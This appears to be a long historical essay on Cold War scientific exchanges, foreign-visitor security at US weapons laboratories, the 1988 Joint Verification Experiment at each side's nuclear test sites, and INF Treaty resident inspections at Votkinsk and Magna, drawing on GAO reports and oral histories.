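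The Soviet Union probably kept teachers' families at home partly to give the teachers a strong reason to return. When it began exchanging university teachers with the United States in 1974, nearly all the Americans took their families, while every Soviet teacher came without his. Byrnes reports this difference without explaining it, and money or housing may also have contributed.

Some delegations included a person with other duties, such as the translator who watched the first Pugwash meeting for the KGB. The agreements allowed extra places that such people, among others, could fill. For example, a group of 25 language teachers could bring one or two "observers or specialists", and the Americans had the same right. Travellers, including the Pugwash delegates, also wrote reports when they got home.

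In the Soviet Union, the ministry in charge of universities screened scholars' contacts with foreigners. Harvard officials found out by accident that their president's letters to the head of Leningrad State University went first to the ministry, which did not always forward them. The first Harvard professor to visit Leningrad under a direct arrangement between the two universities arrived in May 1960, just after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Leningrad State would not receive him, and he met no scholars.

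A host could also accuse an invited guest of spying. In autumn 1966, while Marshall Shulman of Harvard's Russian Research Center was spending a month in Moscow discussing disarmament with Soviet academics, the government newspaper *Izvestia* accused him of blackmail and espionage. *Exchange Official Scores Izvestia* (1966) reported that Byrnes called the attack "unwarranted and irresponsible". A host loses very little by making such an accusation, and in doing so warns its own scientists to be careful about whom they talk to.

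### A visit to an American weapons laboratory

The Department of Energy, which owns the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, had detailed written rules for foreign visitors. GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988) compared those rules with what the laboratories did. About 6,700 foreigners visited between January 1986 and September 1987. The auditors reviewed the files of 181 visitors from communist countries and 637 from other countries that the department considered sensitive, such as India, Israel and Pakistan.

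#### The request and the indices check

In 1986, a Livermore physicist who wanted to invite a Soviet colleague to talk about laser fusion, for example, became the host and filled in a request with the guest's name, the dates, the purpose and the subject. A request got extra scrutiny if the guest came from one of 68 sensitive countries, if the subject was on the sensitive subjects list, or if the guest would enter a secure area.

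The laboratory then had to request an indices check of FBI and CIA files, which the department's regional offices required for every visitor from a communist country. The visit could begin before the results arrived. Of the 181 visitors from communist countries, 176 needed a check. The department received results for six of them (about 3 percent) before the visit began and for 51 during or after it, and obtained none for the other 119.

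Livermore requested background checks on its communist visitors and eventually got results for 43 of the 60, but only three arrived in time. Los Alamos got results for 14 of its 94 communist visitors and Sandia for none of its 22, because the office that supervised both labs had failed to request nearly all the missing checks. Livermore's checks were late because some requests arrived less than three weeks before the visit, and the agencies sometimes took more than six months to answer requests made two or three months ahead. In August 1986 Livermore's supervising office tried to fix this by ordering that no communist visitor could enter until his results arrived. Of the 30 who came over the following months, two had completed checks, 15 had waivers, and 13 had neither.

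Late results were a serious problem because the department rarely refused a visitor over a bad result. It usually assigned closer escorts, shortened the stay or restricted the buildings and topics, none of which it could do after the guest had left. In one case, the department learned of a guest's connections with a foreign intelligence service six weeks after a visit of several days. A different visitor, who had suspected intelligence connections, went to two laboratories within a week. Staff at one of them escorted him into a secure area, although the local manager had told headquarters that he would keep the visitor in public areas.

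Even barring a visitor did not always keep him away from laboratory staff. The department barred one man who, according to a federal official, was collecting information on American nuclear weapons and other sensitive subjects. He met laboratory staff off the site instead, got into another federal facility, and watched his program run on a supercomputer with the host's help. An Austrian whose background check had raised concerns at one laboratory later visited another several times, because nobody had told the second laboratory about them.

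The department also had a secret list of foreign organisations that it suspected of nuclear weapons work. It had drawn up the list so the Commerce Department could refer suspicious exports to it. Sixty-five of the 637 visitors from other sensitive countries came from organisations on this list, and officials in the regional offices did not know the list existed.

#### The sensitive subjects list

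The list had 18 entries in the 1980s. Some were specific, such as heavy water production, and others were very broad, such as "nuclear weapons supporting technologies". Headquarters had to approve any visit that involved a listed topic. The physicist's topic was listed under its technical name, inertial confinement fusion, which means compressing a pellet of fuel with lasers or particle beams until its atoms fuse. This process may one day generate electricity, but it also reproduces on a tiny scale some of what happens in a hydrogen bomb.

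In the 818 files, the laboratories had declared only one sensitive visit, by an Indian scientist attending a workshop on reprocessing nuclear fuel. GAO found at least 37 more. Eleven Chinese visitors had come to Livermore and three Soviets to Los Alamos to discuss inertial confinement fusion. Headquarters had reviewed 15 of the 37, but only because the visitors came from communist countries. Another 14 visits involved subjects that were useful for weapons but missing from the list. For example, two Chinese visitors had discussed making parts for special cameras used in nuclear tests.

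Los Alamos officials reasonably objected to the list of sensitive subjects because virtually everything the laboratory's scientists did had uses in both weapons and basic science. They had no guidance on the vague entries, so they asked their classification office and generally treated any subject it called unclassified as open for discussion. This defeated the purpose of the list, which was to identify subjects that were sensitive even though they were unclassified. Headquarters officials replied in the 1990s that sensitivity depends on what the visitor's country already knows and wants, which a host cannot judge. They were probably right, but that is an argument for having someone else fill in that part of the form.

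The list also included detecting nuclear explosions, so an American needed the same approval to discuss with a Russian how to catch violations of a test ban as to discuss uranium enrichment.

#### The escort and the report

For visits that raised concern, the laboratory had to write a security plan. Someone would inspect the area beforehand, put up signs warning employees that an uncleared person was present, and review the escorts' duties with them. The host had to send headquarters a report within 30 days of a visit by someone from a communist country, or of any visit that involved a sensitive subject or secure area. The report had to cover the topics that interested the visitor most, any opinions he had expressed, what he had revealed about his own country's programmes, and any documents exchanged. Such reports would have been useful to intelligence analysts as well as to security officers.

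The department received 89 of the 248 required security plans. Hosts were required to file 187 reports after visits. They filed 44 on time, filed others as late as 496 days after the visit, and never wrote 55, including 40 at Sandia.

These numbers undermine the department's defence of its system. Officials told the auditors that indices checks were only a supplement, since the files contain only people who have already come to somebody's attention. They said they treated every foreign visitor as a potential risk and relied mainly on security plans and host reports. That policy is sensible if the plans and reports exist. But some of their colleagues said the department had a false sense of security because such poor checks had found few problems.

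### The same laboratories in the 1990s

The Department of Energy (DOE) revised its rules on foreign visitors in 1989 and again in 1992, set up a counterintelligence office and built a shared computer network for visitor records. Visits increased sharply after the Cold War ended. *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist* (Fultz 1998), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that visits from China to DOE's three nuclear weapons laboratories rose from 67 a year in the late 1980s to 488 a year in 1994–96. Visits from the Soviet Union and its successor states rose from 33 to 839 a year between the same periods.

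Los Alamos and Sandia couldn't keep up with the paperwork, and some visits did not take place because checks were late. In August 1994 they began using a partial exemption granted by the department, under which they had to request checks only for visitors who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Livermore did not ask for an exemption. GAO counted the results at all three laboratories for its 1997 audit, and the totals and percentages below for China and Russia combine those figures.

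| 1994–96 | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from sensitive countries | 1,602 | 2,714 | 1,156 | 5,472 |
| Checks obtained | 700 (44%) | 139 (5%) | 53 (5%) | 892 (16%) |
| Checks on visitors from China | 185 of 474 (39%) | 12 of 746 (2%) | 2 of 244 (1%) | 199 of 1,464 (14%) |
| Checks on visitors from Russia | 302 of 653 (46%) | 116 of 1,110 (10%) | 33 of 474 (7%) | 451 of 2,237 (20%) |
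| Counterintelligence staff, 1996 (full-time equivalent) | 5.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 9.4 |

The percentages slightly understate the coverage because headquarters did not repeat a check when it had a current one on file. This can't explain the wide gap between Livermore and Los Alamos. In 1996 Livermore had roughly one counterintelligence officer for every 100 visitors from sensitive countries, while Los Alamos had one for about every 900.

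The exemption made the indices check at Los Alamos and Sandia depend largely on whether the host declared a sensitive subject, which hosts did unreliably. If a host left that part of the form blank, the visit skipped the subject review and usually the indices check as well. The laboratories declared 72 sensitive visits between January 1994 and July 1996. The auditors reviewed 167 others and found many that seemed to belong on the list, including 16 at Livermore on inertial confinement fusion. At Los Alamos, an Indian visitor from a defence-related facility had worked on compounds of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and a Russian visit had dealt with detecting secret nuclear tests.

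#### Who got in without a check

GAO documented 13 people with suspected ties to foreign intelligence who entered the labs without a background check, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia. Sandia had approved visits by eight more such people, but its records were too poor to show whether they came. These are minimum figures because the CIA refused to share its files with the auditors.

About 4 percent of the checks the department obtained turned up derogatory information. If the same share applied to the 4,580 visits without a new check, roughly 180 of them involved someone with such information on file. The real number may well be lower, because Los Alamos and Sandia requested checks mainly for the riskier visits, and some people came more than once. Derogatory information also doesn't prove that someone was a spy, and GAO could not confirm that any of the 13 had compromised American security.

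The department accepted GAO's recommendations but thought the auditors overrated background checks. It argued that foreign intelligence services increasingly relied on "non-official collectors", scientists or business people who gather information without being intelligence officers and whose background checks would show nothing suspicious. GAO replied that a check was only one factor among several. The department's point seems right, and it matters most for China and Russia, where the state could ask almost any scientist for help. But if a clean check means little, the department needed to be stricter about what visitors discussed and how they were escorted, and its controls in both areas were also weak.

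Some hosts worked around the rules. One received visitors from sensitive countries on ten occasions without following the approval procedures. Another met foreigners off the site after an official told him that he might get a reprimand but would not lose his security clearance. When a third was told to limit his assistants' access after hours, he moved them and the research to a building outside the laboratory. These hosts wanted to get on with their work, and the penalties were mild. Los Alamos let foreign visitors into its less protected buildings at night without an escort, to preserve what one official called a "campus atmosphere".

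Two laboratories improved their screening at fairly low cost while the auditors were still at work. In August 1996 Livermore began sending every request for a visitor from a sensitive country to an official in its arms control programme who had worked with nuclear weapons. He found most visits harmless and flagged a few that needed changes. In December Sandia gave a similar job to an export control official.

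### How much open contact gave away

Whether this screening was worthwhile depends on how much a foreign state could learn from scientific contact. The best-known study of that question is *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but concluded that open scientific communication, including contact with universities, had contributed only a very small part. Most of the loss had come through espionage, illegal exports, legal purchases and other routes.

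Corson's panel recommended leaving most university research alone. It would allow restrictions in a grey area only if the field was moving quickly towards application, the technology had a direct military use, the Soviet Union would gain a significant advantage soon, and no other country was likely to supply the same knowledge. The last condition would have removed much from the Energy Department's list. Laboratory managers told GAO in the 1990s that scientists around the world studied and published on most aspects of inertial confinement fusion.

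Intelligence and security officials stressed the danger. Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, warned scientists in January 1982 that they would face government restrictions unless they agreed to some voluntary review of their work. Yet he too told the Senate that year that exchanges of scientists and students accounted for only a small share of what Moscow obtained. Officials and scientists disagreed less about the size of that share than their public quarrel suggested. They differed more over how valuable it might be, because a visitor who learns how to solve an important problem may help Moscow more than stolen equipment would.

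The weapons laboratories were also a special case. According to GAO, a 1983 study for the Energy Department concluded that a significant amount of important technology may have gone to potential adversaries through visits and assignments. The department's own assessments in 1984 and 1985 found that an observer could work out classified information from unclassified data and from watching activity at its sites. These findings concern possible losses, and the evidence of actual losses is mostly secret. Corson's conclusion is persuasive for universities, but it is much less reassuring about a foreign physicist who works near bomb designers for two years.

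### The 1998 directive

In early 1998 President Clinton ordered the department to reform its counterintelligence and tighten its controls on foreign visitors. Most of his directive, PDD-61, was secret. Under the public part, as Fultz described it, a senior FBI official would run the department's counterintelligence programme, with direct access to the leaders of the department and of the intelligence community. The department would also have to set goals and performance measures for the programme and write them into its contracts with the laboratories.

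The laboratories' contracts limited headquarters' control over counterintelligence. The University of California ran Livermore and Los Alamos for the government, and Lockheed Martin ran Sandia. Until recently, each laboratory had paid for counterintelligence entirely out of its own overheads, so it decided how many officers to hire. Headquarters had never set performance measures because the contracts did not oblige the laboratories to meet any. The contracts also gave it no power to make them act on an inspection. It had carried out only one, at Los Alamos in 1996, which found a single counterintelligence officer who was barely meeting the minimum requirements.

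While carrying out the directive, the department also planned to let laboratory directors approve visits from sensitive countries and on sensitive subjects, because headquarters took too long. Fultz advised against doing this yet because the laboratories had handled such responsibilities badly before, and the department had agreed with GAO's recommendations in 1988 but never fully carried them out. He told Congress in October 1998 that it would probably have to keep checking.

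## Measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites

In the summer of 1986, American seismologists began setting up instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They did so under an agreement made that May between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The agreement, which neither government had signed, also provided for similar stations near the Nevada Test Site. Cochran, who negotiated it, writes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the project's purpose was to demonstrate that seismic stations inside a country can verify a test ban. The project was private only on the American side, since the Academy could hardly have let foreigners into that part of Kazakhstan without the Soviet leadership's approval.

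Some seismic waves die out within about 2,000 kilometres, so stations abroad never record them. The three stations in Kazakhstan could record these waves, including high-frequency ones that help tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The joint team also set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the stations were and how such blasts differ from nuclear ones.

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a long moratorium, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. The Americans could still use the stations to study the local geology between tests, so the shutdowns protected less than they seem to. The US government was unenthusiastic about the project and apparently delayed visas for Soviet seismologists who wanted to see the American sites.

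### Why Washington wanted to measure close up

From 1983 the Reagan administration argued that it needed to measure the shock wave in the rock beside the bomb to check compliance with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty capped tests at 150 kilotons, and both governments said they would respect the cap, though neither had ratified the treaty. The State Department put the error in its seismic estimates of Soviet tests at a factor of two, with 95 percent confidence, so a test at the limit could be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

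Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, was sceptical that inspectors needed to attend every large test. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had done some of his analysis for *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress. Even with an error factor of two, he wrote, a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of looking legal, and two such tests had one chance in 1,600. The State Department expected the shock-wave method to reduce the factor to 1.3 at the Soviet site. But recent studies suggested that seismology could also reach 1.3, from outside the Soviet Union, once the site had been calibrated, and a few well-measured explosions might be enough to calibrate it.

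Those inspectors would have been a serious security problem. Drilling the holes and lowering the bomb took eight to ten weeks, and foreign staff would be on site throughout. They would have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, to make sure its shape would not distort the measurement. For tests of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers powered by a nuclear explosion, even the outside of the canister could reveal secrets. The American government studied the problem and decided it could accept Soviet visitors in Nevada.

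As in 1958, each government favoured the technique that suited its policy. Moscow wanted to ban all tests and emphasised seismology. Washington, despite its suspicion of Moscow, preferred the more intrusive shock-wave method. That method is useless for finding a secret test, and Lamb thought it would be unreliable if the cap fell below several tens of kilotons, so it could verify the existing limit and very little else. *The Politics of Verification*, an article in *Science & Global Security*, reports that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing and insisted on ratifying the old treaties before considering any.

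In April 1987 the Soviets suggested that the two sides try both methods at each other's test sites. They first proposed that each country bring its own bomb to the other's site, so that the visitors would know the yield from the design. Under the final agreement, each host supplied the bomb instead. The foreign ministers signed the agreement on the Joint Verification Experiment in Moscow at the end of May 1988. The agreement and its annex ran to 105 single-spaced pages.

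### How CORRTEX works

The American instrument was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and run a coaxial cable down it to slightly below the bomb's depth. A recorder on the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shorts it out, and each pulse bounces back from the highest crushed point. Analysts use the time a pulse takes to return to calculate how much cable is still intact, and from that how far the shock wave has travelled. A bigger explosion drives the shock wave faster.

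They convert distance to yield with an empirical rule, the Los Alamos formula:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time since the explosion in milliseconds. The formula holds only briefly, from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds for a 150-kiloton test. At one millisecond it simplifies to R = 6.29 × W^0.175. Suppose the cable runs straight down a hole ten metres from the bomb.

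| One millisecond after the explosion | 100 kilotons | 150 kilotons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the shock wave | 14.1 m | 15.1 m | 1.0 m |
| Crushed cable above the bomb's level | 9.9 m | 11.3 m | 1.4 m |

A legal test of 100 kilotons and one at the limit differ by 1.4 metres of cable, which a pulse travels and returns along in about 14 billionths of a second. The recorder can measure this, since its typical error is half a billionth of a second, or about two kilotons at the limit. Surveying is harder because any percentage error in the radius becomes nearly six times as large in the yield. If the surveyors misjudge the ten metres between the hole and the bomb by half a metre, the estimate is off by nearly 20 kilotons.

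The speed of the pulses also varies with temperature and from one reel of cable to the next. An uncorrected error of half a percent over 650 metres of cable would come to more than three metres. *Explosive Performance Measurements on Large, Multiple-Hole Arrays* (McKown, Eilers and Williams, 1995) describes how the engineers put loops of known length into the cable at measured points. As the shock wave crosses a loop, the record jumps by that length, and analysts use the jumps to correct the speed.

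The formula has no solid theory behind it. Los Alamos fitted it to past explosions, nearly all of them in Nevada, and different groups have used constants that change the yield estimate by tens of percent. It worked well for a 62-kiloton test in granite but gave about 60 percent of the true yield for a small test in loose sediment. To trust the result, an inspector therefore needs rock samples and a geological survey of the host's test site.

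### Keeping the bomb's design off the cable

A nuclear explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, and any cable nearby picks it up like an aerial. Lamb warned that a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design and performance. For example, James Magruder, who managed operations at the Nevada site, said in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with James Magruder* (2007) that a cable too close to the bomb could give information on its staging, meaning how the first explosion sets off the second in a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets had worried about this from the start, and it held up the talks in Geneva for a long time.

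The two signals can be separated because they occur at different times. The temperature inside the bomb climbs to about ten million degrees within about a microsecond, but the useful cable data from a 150-kiloton test begin some 500 microseconds later. In principle, a device between the cable and the recorder can block the early signal without losing any data the inspector is entitled to. Each side had an anti-intrusiveness device for this purpose. Since the host's device might also distort the visitor's measurement, the two sides exchanged designs, questions and answers, and after the Nevada test they exchanged plots of the device's behaviour along with the shock-wave data. The Department of Energy's *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, which lists the American files on the experiment by title, shows these exchanges running from July to September 1988.

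Blocking the pulse completely would have created another problem, because CORRTEX used its arrival to time the explosion. The yield estimate is very sensitive to that time. By the Los Alamos formula, if the host convinced the visitors that the bomb had gone off a twentieth of a millisecond earlier than it had, a 150-kiloton test would look like about 131 kilotons at the one-millisecond point. The visitors might notice, since the rest of the curve would fit badly. The department's list has fifteen items on triggering at the Soviet site, most of them from the two weeks before the test. Titles such as "Denial of Verifiable Timing" suggest that the Soviets wanted to supply the start signal themselves and that the Americans wanted one they could check. The Soviets had the same worry in Nevada, and two days after the test there they asked for an absolute reference to the moment of explosion.

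The visitors' equipment could also have hidden a bug. Under rules first worked out for the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, the visiting team brought two complete sets of equipment. The hosts could open every box, and they chose which set the visitors would use. Anyone hiding a bug would have had to put it in both sets and get it past the hosts' engineers. The Soviets sealed their equipment at Dulles Airport near Washington before an American aircraft flew it west. The titles of the files suggest that the Soviets also inspected the American recording station at Semipalatinsk and pressed for the removal of items that the measurement did not need.

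These inspections produced intelligence too. The Soviets handed over dozens of manuals and blueprints for their recording trailer, which contained a Soviet Elektronika 60 computer, Hungarian terminals and a Polish printer. The US Defense Intelligence Agency classified its translations of more than a dozen of the manuals as confidential, although the Soviets had supplied the originals. It was presumably hiding what Americans had learned, or which parts had interested them.

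### Strangers at the test sites

In January 1988, before the two sides had settled any of this, each sent 20 experts to visit the other's test site. The Americans went first. Magruder recalled that there were armed guards and that the Americans could walk freely only in their hotel and just outside it. The Soviets showed them a drilling rig, a command post and a bomb canister. Magruder thought the canister was beautifully designed. It was built almost like a submarine because the Soviets struck water about 15 metres down. He could also see that it was smaller than an American one because the Soviets took fewer measurements.

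Troy Wade, the most senior Energy Department official in the weapons programme, met the Soviet delegation in New York and took it to Nevada. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), he remembered asking the delegation's leader, Igor Palenykh, to keep to friendly remarks at the airport press conference. Palenykh told the reporters, in effect, that his side did not trust the United States and did not believe the measurements would work. At the site the delegation toured a CORRTEX trailer and watched workmen bundle cable to be lowered down a hole. According to the captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, the workmen staged the cable demonstration just for the visitors. Staging lets the host show a procedure without showing a real test, and is probably one of the easiest protections to arrange.

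Both delegations included intelligence officers. Wade said the Americans knew there were KGB men among the visitors and had "appropriate people" of their own. One evening the hosts took everyone to see the Las Vegas magicians Siegfried and Roy, and had a group photograph taken on stage with the white tigers. Wade said the two KGB men were identifiable in the photograph because they stood at the back and tried to hide their faces. The two sides had also agreed to draw their teams from the rank and file of their testing programmes. Wade thought only the Americans had complied, since the Soviets sent Viktor Mikhailov, one of their best weapons scientists. His presence was informative because the Americans had known very little about the people in the Soviet programme. Wade's colleagues concluded that the Soviets were better than they had thought and that the Americans ought to worry more.

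The two men disagreed about how the site's workers felt. Wade described "huge tension" and said many cooks, drillers and miners did not want the enemy there. Magruder thought most of the testing community welcomed the visitors. Both were speaking sixteen years later, and they may have had different people in mind, since physicists had more to gain than cooks from meeting Mikhailov. Magruder also said the site protected its secrets well, mostly by means that visitors never noticed. The visible measures included security briefings, written rules of conduct, escorts and a daily meeting where each side could raise complaints. Relations at Semipalatinsk were not always smooth; the American files include one titled "U.S. Inspectors Caught".

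The hardest argument at the Soviet test site was over drilling the CORRTEX hole, which had to be straight, parallel to the main shaft and about ten metres from the bomb. (Wade remembered thirty metres, but he was probably thinking of feet.) The Soviets said that they could not drill it, and the Americans did not believe them until the Soviets tried and the hole came out crooked. Washington then offered to send an American crew to drill it. Wade expected the Soviets to refuse, because American military transports would have to fly into Soviet Central Asia, but they agreed. The planes carried Soviet navigators. When one landed near the test site, someone there asked whether it was war, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. The rig weighed 50 tonnes, and Wade put the cost of the hole at roughly $12 million. The American crew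 wore out a variety of drill bits in the granite. They also cut rock cores from more than 600 metres down and shipped some to Los Alamos.

### The two explosions

The Americans fired the first bomb, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The Soviets had put their recording trailer much closer to the explosion than they did at home, because that was where the Americans put theirs. The Soviets feared that the shock would destroy it and that their hosts had planned this to embarrass them. According to Magruder, the first thing Mikhailov said after the explosion was that the trailer was still there. The Soviets used their own version of the method, in which the shock wave destroys a row of switches one after another. They reportedly also recorded the test on the private NRDC stations nearby.

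The Energy Department filed its own yield results for Kearsarge as secret, so the public figures come from press reports that Lamb collected.

| Kearsarge, 1988 press reports | Yield |
|---|---|
| Expected beforehand | about 140 kilotons |
| American seismic network | about 140 kilotons |
| First American shock-wave measurement | slightly over 150 kilotons |
| Second American shock-wave measurement | slightly over 160 kilotons |

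If these reports are right, the administration's preferred method appeared to show the United States exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, while the method it considered inadequate gave the expected result. The State Department had said the shock-wave method was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada. Lamb calculated that, if this was true and the bomb really yielded 140 kilotons, two readings as high as these would occur about one time in 300. Either the bomb was stronger than planned, or the method was less precise than the department had said, even in the rock that American engineers knew best. A reading above 150 kilotons proves little by itself, because about half of all unbiased estimates of a test at exactly 150 kilotons will be too high.

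The experiment could not settle which method was right. Once the two sides had given up the idea of exchanging bombs, the visitors had no independent figure for the yield. The agreement instead treated the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, so the shock-wave method was judged largely against itself. The Energy Department reportedly decided to check Kearsarge by radiochemistry, which analyses the debris of the explosion. This method can be very accurate, but it may require knowledge of the bomb's design and can reveal more about it, so it was of little use to foreign inspectors.

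The Soviets fired their bomb near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, in a test the Americans called Shagan. McKown and colleagues report that CORRTEX worked there too. The list of files includes a yield estimate dated six days later, but doesn't give the number. The US government was so committed to the shock-wave method that it chose not to record the test on seismometers near the site. The Americans still learned a lot about seismic measurement. In June each side had given the other the yields, geological data and seismic records of five of its earlier large tests. With this information and the cores and measurements from Semipalatinsk, American analysts could correct their estimates of past Soviet explosions.

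The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Mikhailov as later saying that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. A counterintelligence officer might have considered those conversations the main risk. The acquaintances made in 1988 later helped the two countries' weapons laboratories start working together directly.

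### The 1990 protocol

The negotiators in Geneva left the 1974 treaty unchanged and wrote a new protocol on verification. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 1 June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave on site and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to take rock samples. Each government got the method it had argued for. A working group on anti-intrusiveness devices and a "trigger conditioner" appear in American files from the following years, so engineers apparently kept working on ways to transmit only the moment of an explosion.

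In practice, the protocol gave Moscow more access to Nevada than it gave Washington to the Soviet sites. Magruder recalled that Soviet or Russian teams came to measure one or two American tests and declined to come to others. The Americans never measured another Soviet test, because Moscow did not carry out one large enough to give them the right to do so.

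## Hosting inspectors while protecting what the treaty does not cover

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also gave inspectors the right to live beside each other's missile plants for up to 13 years. They moved in during the summer of 1988, whereas the teams that measured each other's nuclear tests that year went home when the work was done. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the American inspection agency's official history, counts 130 Soviet and 31 American sites that the treaty opened to inspection. Many of these sites presumably held secrets unrelated to the banned missiles.

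Hosts protect such secrets through managed access, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists the usual methods. A host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. But a host who gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way, so that it can't use managed access simply to refuse them.

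The INF Treaty applied the same idea mostly through a size threshold. Under its inspection protocol, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hold a banned item. If they found a large covered object at a missile plant, the host had to show that it was not a banned missile, for example by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object.

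### Living outside a missile plant

Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, was the hardest site to monitor. Its missile plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, so the Soviets could have hidden an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. The United States had no plant like this. It opened a rocket motor factory at Magna, Utah, to inspectors for reciprocity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history.

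| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Banned missiles once made there | SS-12, SS-20, SS-23 | Pershing II (rocket motors) |
| First resident team, July 1988 | 24 Americans | 22 Soviets |
| Most inspectors allowed at once | 30 | 30 |
| Permanent housing, from April 1989 | Compound outside the plant gate | Apartments in a suburb several miles away |

Neither team could enter the plant it monitored. The inspectors watched the exits around the clock and patrolled the fence, which at Votkinsk was 4.7 kilometres long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* recounts that the Americans always worked in pairs and that Soviet escorts with interpreters attended every measurement. At Magna, the Soviets could inspect only cargo that was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, or that contained a missile stage.

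Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, for leisure only and with their escorts' permission. In practice, the Americans at Votkinsk had much less freedom to go out. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a full day ahead to leave. The Soviets refused about half of these requests and sent an escort on every outing. Her letter, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the official history, also describes dinners with Soviet officials in the forest and an Easter service at an Orthodox church.

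The host also controlled photography. On most inspections, visitors could bring instant cameras but could not operate them. They asked an escort to take each picture, and the camera produced two prints, one for each side. The host could therefore decide what else appeared in the frame and knew exactly which pictures the visitors took away.

Officials examined the visitors' equipment every time it entered the country and impounded anything that had no use in the inspection. Between inspections, equipment kept at the airport stayed in a storeroom that neither side could open alone. When the Soviets brought their own prefabricated monitoring building to Utah in July 1988, American officials inspected it at the airport before workers installed it, according to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*.

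### Watching the inspectors

The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) in January 1988 to send inspectors abroad and escort Soviet inspectors at American sites. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a bigger role, but the planners put OSIA in the Pentagon, mainly because it had the people and money to build the agency within 90 days. They also considered the service chiefs' worry about Soviet inspectors on their bases.

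The director of the FBI chose OSIA's first deputy director for counterintelligence, Edward Curran. OSIA's escorts stayed with the inspectors, while the FBI, whose job was to catch spies inside the United States, covered what the escorts could not see. When ten Soviet inspectors came to a General Dynamics plant in San Diego in 1988, an Air Force spokesman said that they had practically "the run of the place". An intelligence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* said that FBI agents would be "hanging from the rafters", and guessed before the visit that the inspectors would be ten of the KGB's best.

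The two governments could screen inspectors before they arrived. Each side submitted lists of up to 200 names, and the other had 20 days to object. The Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States rejected eight Soviet nominees as suspected spies. Seven of the eight were going to live at Magna. American officials said the Soviets had listening posts and agents on both coasts but none in the middle of the country. The inspectors' homes had the same protection as a diplomat's, so the Americans could not search them. One fear was that a Soviet engineer would buy parts at a local electronics shop and build a receiver in his flat.

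American intelligence officials had long argued over whether to keep out every known agent or let some in and watch whom they met, and a source said that they sometimes let them in. This makes the eight rejections hard to interpret, since officials may have approved other names because they recognised no agents among them, or because they recognised some and wanted to watch them. Moscow rejected none of the Americans. It may have been less worried, or have preferred to watch the suspects at Votkinsk, where they would be easy to follow.

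The Americans also planned to collect intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*, Pentagon sources said in early 1988 that inspectors in the Soviet Union would gather military and industrial intelligence, and that escorts in the United States would have some counterintelligence duties. The protocol did little to prevent this collection, because inspectors needed only their own government's permission to disclose what they learned.

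There is very little public evidence of anything worse. The rejected nominees' links to Soviet intelligence are evidence of whom Moscow wanted to send, but not of what the inspectors who arrived did. American counterintelligence officers said they saw no decline in Soviet spying during those years, but they were talking about consulates, students and tourists as much as inspectors. If either side caught a resident inspector stealing secrets, it seems to have dealt with him quietly. The protocol made that easy, because a host who found that an inspector had broken the rules could have him removed from the list and sent home.

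### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

At first, the Americans at Votkinsk worked by hand. A former inspector, writing in The American Conservative, remembered squeezing into railcars with a clipboard and a measuring tape. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a canister, have the Soviets open it, and look inside.

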